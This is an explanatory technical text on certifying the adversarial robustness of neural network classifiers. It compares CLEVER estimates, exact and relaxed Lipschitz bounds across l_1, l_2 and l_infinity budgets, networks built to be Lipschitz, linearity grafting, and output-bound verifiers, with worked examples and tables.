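Six months later, Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using the scores before the softmax. They added that when CLEVER samples many random points, some are likely to fall outside small regions with misleading gradients. They also intend CLEVER for developers who know how their own model works and can therefore keep the rounding step when computing the scores but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. Researchers had already used this technique to attack defenses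 of this kind.

They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet photographs, hiding the gradient either by reducing each color value from 8 bits to 3 or by JPEG compression. With a random target class, the average l_2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the transformations did not make the model look more robust.

The reply shows that CLEVER can handle gradient masking that the developer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for this and suggested removing the staircase. Using the scores before the softmax doesn't help with saturated units deeper in the network, and the substitute gradient is that of a slightly different function from the one being evaluated. The objection that an estimate can be too low without warning still stands, and Luo and colleagues also conclude that CLEVER does not provide a formal certificate.

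Methods that aim for a true bound can fail in the same way if the program underestimates L, because the certificate divides by L and the radius comes out too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a program for certifying networks, found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an established certification method. In one demonstration, that code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows.

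## Computing gradient bounds for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity budgets

A certificate needs an upper bound on the dual norm of the margin's gradient over a whole region. The budget's norm affects both how hard the exact maximum is to compute and how loose the easily computed bounds are.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows most of the differences:

f(x) = relu(x_1 + x_2) + relu(x_1 − x_2)

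Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient is (2, 0) where both units are on, (1, 1) where only the first is on, (1, −1) where only the second is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. The largest norm among these four vectors is 2 whether measured in l_1, l_2 or l_infinity, so the Lipschitz constant of f is 2 for all three budgets.

### Gradients at kinks

On the borders between the four regions, f has a kink and no gradient. The proof that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient assumed a continuously differentiable function, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends the result to these networks with the generalized Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975. At a point x, this set contains every limit of Jacobians at differentiable points that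 approach x, and all weighted averages of these limits. At the origin, the generalized Jacobian of f is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1).

By the theorem, the Lipschitz constant on an open set is the largest operator norm of any matrix in the generalized Jacobians there, for any choice of input and output norms. The proof is difficult because the segment from x to y may run along a kink for its whole length. But a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem), so there are differentiable points arbitrarily close to the segment, and at some of them the slope in the same direction is almost as large as the slope along the segment, or larger. The kinks can then be ignored, because the norm of an average never exceeds the largest of the norms averaged. Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open set, but their proof uses the segment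 from x to y, so the set has to be convex, as it does for smooth functions.

Software can still get the gradient wrong at a kink. The function 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. PyTorch sets the derivative of relu at 0 to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this can't happen if the network is in "general position", which roughly means that no more units switch at any one point than there are inputs. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition. One exception is a network without biases that has more first-layer units than inputs, since all these units switch at the origin.

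### How hard the exact constant is to compute

Jordan and Dimakis also show that for l_1 and l_infinity budgets, the constant is hard in general to approximate even roughly. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description.

The proof turns a graph into a network with one input and one second-layer unit per vertex. A vertex's unit is active only if its own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbors are close to −1, so two neighboring units are never active together. Each active unit adds 1 to the l_1 norm of the gradient. The largest l_1 norm is therefore the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. For l_1 budgets, the proof adds one more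 input that feeds every unit, and the derivative with respect to that input equals the number of active units.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that exact computation is NP-hard for every p, even with a single hidden layer.

The norms do differ for input-convex networks, such as the example f. In these networks, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so the output is a convex function of the input. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows that with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the Lipschitz constant is the largest l_q norm of any sum of hidden units' weight vectors. For f, the weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the possible sums are the four gradients above.

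If such a network has no biases, its constant is also the maximum of its output over the unit ball of the budget. A convex function, like a linear one, reaches its maximum over the l_1 or l_infinity ball at a corner. The constant can therefore be found by checking all 2d corners of the l_1 ball, where d is now the number of inputs, or all 2^d corners of the l_infinity ball if d is small. The number of corners does not depend on the number of hidden units.

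Unlike the l_1 and l_infinity balls, the l_2 ball has no corners. Das and colleagues prove that, under the same complexity assumption, no algorithm for any rational p strictly between 1 and infinity can do much better than listing the network's linear regions, which takes time roughly n^(d−1) with n hidden units. The question was posed as an open problem at a 2025 conference on learning theory. Several groups answered it independently in 2026, and an AI pipeline produced one of the proofs for l_2.

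This advantage of l_1 and l_infinity rarely helps with certificates. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it usually isn't convex even when both scores are.

Exact computation is still possible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, uses a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable a, equal to 0 or 1, records whether a ReLU is off or on. Backpropagation multiplies a by a derivative y. If y lies between known limits l and u, the product z = a·y is the only number that satisfies

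l·a ≤ z ≤ u·a and y − u·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ y − l·(1 − a)

These constraints are linear, and similar ones describe the l_1 and l_infinity norms, which are built from absolute values, sums and maxima. The l_2 norm is curved, so linear constraints can't describe it exactly.

LipMIP took 69 seconds on average over l_infinity balls of size 0.1, for networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden units that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to scale to large image classifiers. However, stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

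### The product of layer norms

Bounding each layer separately takes much less computation. If one function enlarges distances by a factor of at most A and the next by at most B, the two together enlarge them by at most A·B. A ReLU never enlarges a distance, so the product of the weight matrices' operator norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) lists the operator norms for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity budgets. Under an l_1 budget, the worst perturbation changes a single input, so the norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights. Under an l_infinity budget, it changes every input in the direction that increases one output, so the norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Under an l_2 budget, the norm is the largest singular value. In the example, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second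 has the single row (1, 1).

| Budget | First layer | Second layer | Product | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| l_2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 |
| l_infinity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The l_infinity bound is twice the true constant because the worst cases of the two layers can't occur together. The perturbation (1, 1) changes the first unit's input by 2 and the second's by 0, and (1, −1) does the reverse. The bound would be reached only if both units changed by 2 at once. The same gap appears without the ReLUs. The two paths from x_2 to the output have weights 1 and −1, which cancel when both units are on, but a row sum adds their absolute values.

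Measuring the hidden layer in the l_1 norm makes the bound exact in this example. A perturbation with l_infinity norm 1 changes the two hidden inputs by |delta_1 + delta_2| and |delta_1 − delta_2|, which add up to at most 2. The first layer's norm from l_infinity to l_1 is therefore 2. The second layer's norm from l_1 to the output is 1, so the product is 2, which is the exact value. However, computing the norm from l_infinity to l_1 is NP-hard for general matrices.

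Activation functions and skip connections can also loosen the bound. Luo and colleagues correct earlier papers that used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid function instead of the true value, 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, this mistake makes the bound 64 times larger than necessary. For a residual block, which adds a layer's input to its output, the general rule is to add the Lipschitz constants of the layer and the skip connection. If both are 1, the bound doubles with every block and reaches about a thousand after ten blocks.

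### Forward in l_p, backward in l_q

The product bound follows a perturbation forward through the network, whereas software computes a gradient backward from the output. Both directions give the same bound if the backward pass uses the dual norm.

For any matrix W, the operator norm of W from l_p to l_p equals the operator norm of its transpose from l_q to l_q. To see this, use the fact that the l_p norm of a vector is its largest inner product with any u in the l_q unit ball:

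max of ||W·delta||_p = max of u · (W·delta) = max of (W^T·u) · delta = max of ||W^T·u||_q

Here delta ranges over the l_p unit ball and u over the l_q unit ball. The last step applies duality again, this time to delta. For example, the largest row sum of W equals the largest column sum of W^T.

Under an l_infinity budget, one needs the l_1 norm of the gradient. The matrix l_1 norm is the largest absolute column sum, but the backward pass uses transposed weight matrices, so the bound uses the largest absolute row sum of each original matrix. For a linear model whose weight matrix is the single row (3, −4, 0, 12), this sum is 19, the l_1 norm of the gradient. Using the largest absolute column sum of the original matrix, 12, would understate the norm and give a false l_infinity certificate.

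### Networks built to have a known constant

A developer can build a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, rather than estimate the Lipschitz constant of a finished network. The product bound on that constant is then 1, so a single forward pass gives the margin and, from it, a certified radius. Most such networks control distances in the l_2 norm.

A large family of matrices, the orthogonal matrices, preserves l_2 length exactly. These matrices describe rotations and reflections. A chain of them also preserves length, so a network can be sensitive where it needs to be without exceeding the gradient bound. The only square matrices that preserve l_1 or l_infinity length reorder the inputs and flip some signs. Any other square matrix whose absolute row sums are at most 1 shrinks some perturbations, and in a deep network this shrinkage can accumulate until the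 margins are too small to certify anything.

Orthogonal matrices are also convenient to train. Brau and colleagues sort the methods into three groups:

- A penalty on W^T·W − I, where I is the identity matrix, pulls the weights toward orthogonality. Training usually stops short of it, so the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix M, the matrix exponential of M − M^T is orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is a rotation by an angle that the training can adjust freely.
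- The optimizer itself can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

The Fourier transform also preserves l_2 length up to a constant factor, which allows developers to constrain a convolution one frequency at a time.

Residual blocks need a special form, such as x − 2·θ^T·relu(θ·x + b)/||θ||², where the matrix θ and the vector b are learned and ||θ|| is the largest singular value of θ. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two branches would give a bound of 3. Attention layers, the core of transformers, are harder to control because their Jacobian is unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

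An l_2 bound is harder to compute than row and column sums, which need no iteration. The usual power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early gives a number too small to be a valid bound. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

Randomized smoothing obtains an l_2 bound without using the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma to the input many times and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often. After a fixed transformation, the probability of each class under this noise has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/sigma for any network. If sigma is 0.5 and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64. The probabilities must be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and each prediction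 requires many forward passes.

For l_infinity, designers can replace the weighted sum inside each unit. In an l_infinity-distance network, a unit computes

||x − w||_infinity + b

where w is its weight vector. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation delta changes this value by at most ||delta||_infinity, so every layer has an l_infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1, with no constraint on w. In terms of duality, the unit's gradient has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1, at the input that differs most from its weight, so its l_1 norm is 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is just as sparse, which makes training difficult. Developers therefore begin with an l_p distance for a moderate p and raise p during training.

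Brau and colleagues report that training l_2 networks on generated images has raised certified accuracy by as much as 8%, and that in one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, each doubling of the training set brought a gain of about 5%.

### Tighter bounds near one input

In a small region around a single image, many ReLUs are always on or always off. Interval arithmetic uses this by first bounding the input of every unit over the region and then bounding every entry of the gradient.

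On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each unit of the example f can be on or off, so the derivative with respect to x_1 lies between 0 and 2, and the derivative with respect to x_2 between −1 and 1. The largest absolute values, 2 and 1, sum to 3, so the l_infinity constant is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the product bound of 4 but still too high, because these two values never occur at the same point.

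Bhowmick and colleagues remove such errors by branch and bound, which works for any p. Their algorithm picks an undecided ReLU and splits the region along the boundary where that ReLU switches. Splitting the square along x_1 + x_2 = 0 lowers the bound to 2 on the side where the first unit is off, but leaves it at 3 on the other side. Splitting that other side along x_1 = x_2 produces regions with the gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1). Every remaining bound is then 2, the exact value. With many undecided units, the number of regions can grow exponentially, but the largest remaining bound is valid at every stage.

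Semidefinite relaxations instead tighten the l_2 bound by considering all the units together. Consider

relu(2x_1) + 2·relu(x_2)

The true l_2 constant is √8, or about 2.83, but the product bound is 2·√5, or about 4.47. Halving the weight into the first unit and doubling the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged and lowers the product to exactly √8. LipSDP, a method by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues, is always at least as tight as the best rescaling of this kind. When a ReLU's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more, which gives one quadratic inequality per unit. LipSDP then uses a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices, to find the best bound that follows from these inequalities.

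LipMIP computes the true constant, so Jordan and Dimakis could use it to measure the errors of other methods. The table gives the average error for the networks that distinguish 1s from 7s and for networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden units, trained on synthetic data and evaluated over the whole unit cube.

| Method | Type of result | 1s and 7s | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
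| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip (intervals) | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of l_2 layer norms, times √d | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's 37% underestimate would make a certified radius 59% too large. None of the upper bounds that take less compute is best in both settings. Interval bounds are tight on a small ball, where few ReLUs are undecided, but loose on the whole cube. LipSDP bounds the l_2 Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so its bound is no tighter on a small ball. Part of the product bound's error comes from converting l_2 to l_infinity.

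Jordan and Dimakis also used the exact values to compare training methods, with a surprising result. In one experiment on synthetic data, single-step adversarial training kept the constant lower than any other method they tried, while an l_2 penalty on the weights made it higher than it was with no regularization.

### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

Undecided ReLUs cause most of the looseness in local bounds. Linearity grafting, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes some of them by replacing selected ReLUs with linear functions whose slope and offset are learned. These functions add no slack because they need no approximation.

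*Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) chooses which ReLUs to replace with linear functions by their effect on the l_infinity Lipschitz constant. Han and Kim start from an adversarially trained network and work backward from the last layer. A unit's score is the width of its input range times its largest absolute weight into the units already selected in the next layer. They replace the highest-scoring units among those that are often undecided, fill the remaining places with the units that are undecided most often, and continue adversarial training.

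An additional "slope loss" is meant to push the remaining undecided units toward being always off (s = 0) or always on (s = 1). The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2·(1 − s)²), is lowest at s = 0 and highest at s = 1, so minimizing it would only turn units off. Replacing 1 − s with 1 − 2s would make the formula match this description.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the reported l_infinity constant was 65.95 after adversarial training and 16.63 after grafting with the slope loss. The table gives accuracies in percent for an l_infinity budget of 2/255. The verified column gives results from alpha-beta-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images. This verifier bounds the outputs and splits undecided ReLUs. IBP and MTL-IBP train on bounds computed with intervals, and CTBench is a library of such methods.

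| Training method | No attack | PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.13 | 63.00 | 36.70 |
| IBP | 61.47 | 51.78 | 49.50 |
| Grafting with slope loss | 71.09 | 56.44 | 52.00 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52 | 62.01 | 57.00 |
| CTBench | 70.99 | 61.06 | 58.30 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, grafting with the slope loss reached a verified accuracy of 21.40% and a clean accuracy of 49.81%. The benefit was largest for a network with 17 million parameters. After adversarial training, this network withstood PGD at 2/255 on 74.06% of the images, but its verified accuracy was only 0.20%. Grafting raised verified accuracy to 51.40% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.56% to 68.86%. On MNIST, by contrast, Chen and colleagues' original selection rule worked better.

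Han and Kim claim to prove that grafting never raises the local Lipschitz constant if the new slopes are at most 1. But their proof replaces the constant with the width of the computed output range divided by 2·epsilon, which can fall when the true constant rises. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. Replacing relu(−x) with −0.4x gives relu(x) + 0.4x, whose slope is 1.4 for positive x. For inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives output ranges of −1 to 1 before the change and −0.4 to 1.4 after it, so the quantity in the proof falls from 1 to 0.9. The verified accuracies don't depend on this proof, because the verifier checks the grafted network directly.

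### When bounding the output works better

A verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole budget without needing a gradient bound, which is often an easier way to prove that a prediction is stable. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + f(x), where f is the example function, and the input is at the origin. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so even the exact gradient bound certifies a radius of only 0.25. But f is a sum of two ReLUs and never negative, so the margin is always at least 0.5 and no perturbation changes the prediction. The gradient bound can't show this because it doesn't distinguish a steep rise in the margin from a steep fall.

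Output bounds are therefore the better choice when a network has many steep regions that can't change the prediction, or when the developer cares about only one budget. They are especially useful for l_infinity, where bounds from layer norms are much looser because they ignore cancellation. Networks trained on output bounds have the two highest verified accuracies in the table above.

The verifier's main drawback is its running time. Han and Kim allowed it up to 300 seconds per image, and their largest grafted network took 31 seconds on average. Each result also covers only the epsilon tested, so finding the largest safe radius takes repeated runs. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a radius for each image in one forward pass, which makes it more practical for a system that must certify every prediction as it runs.
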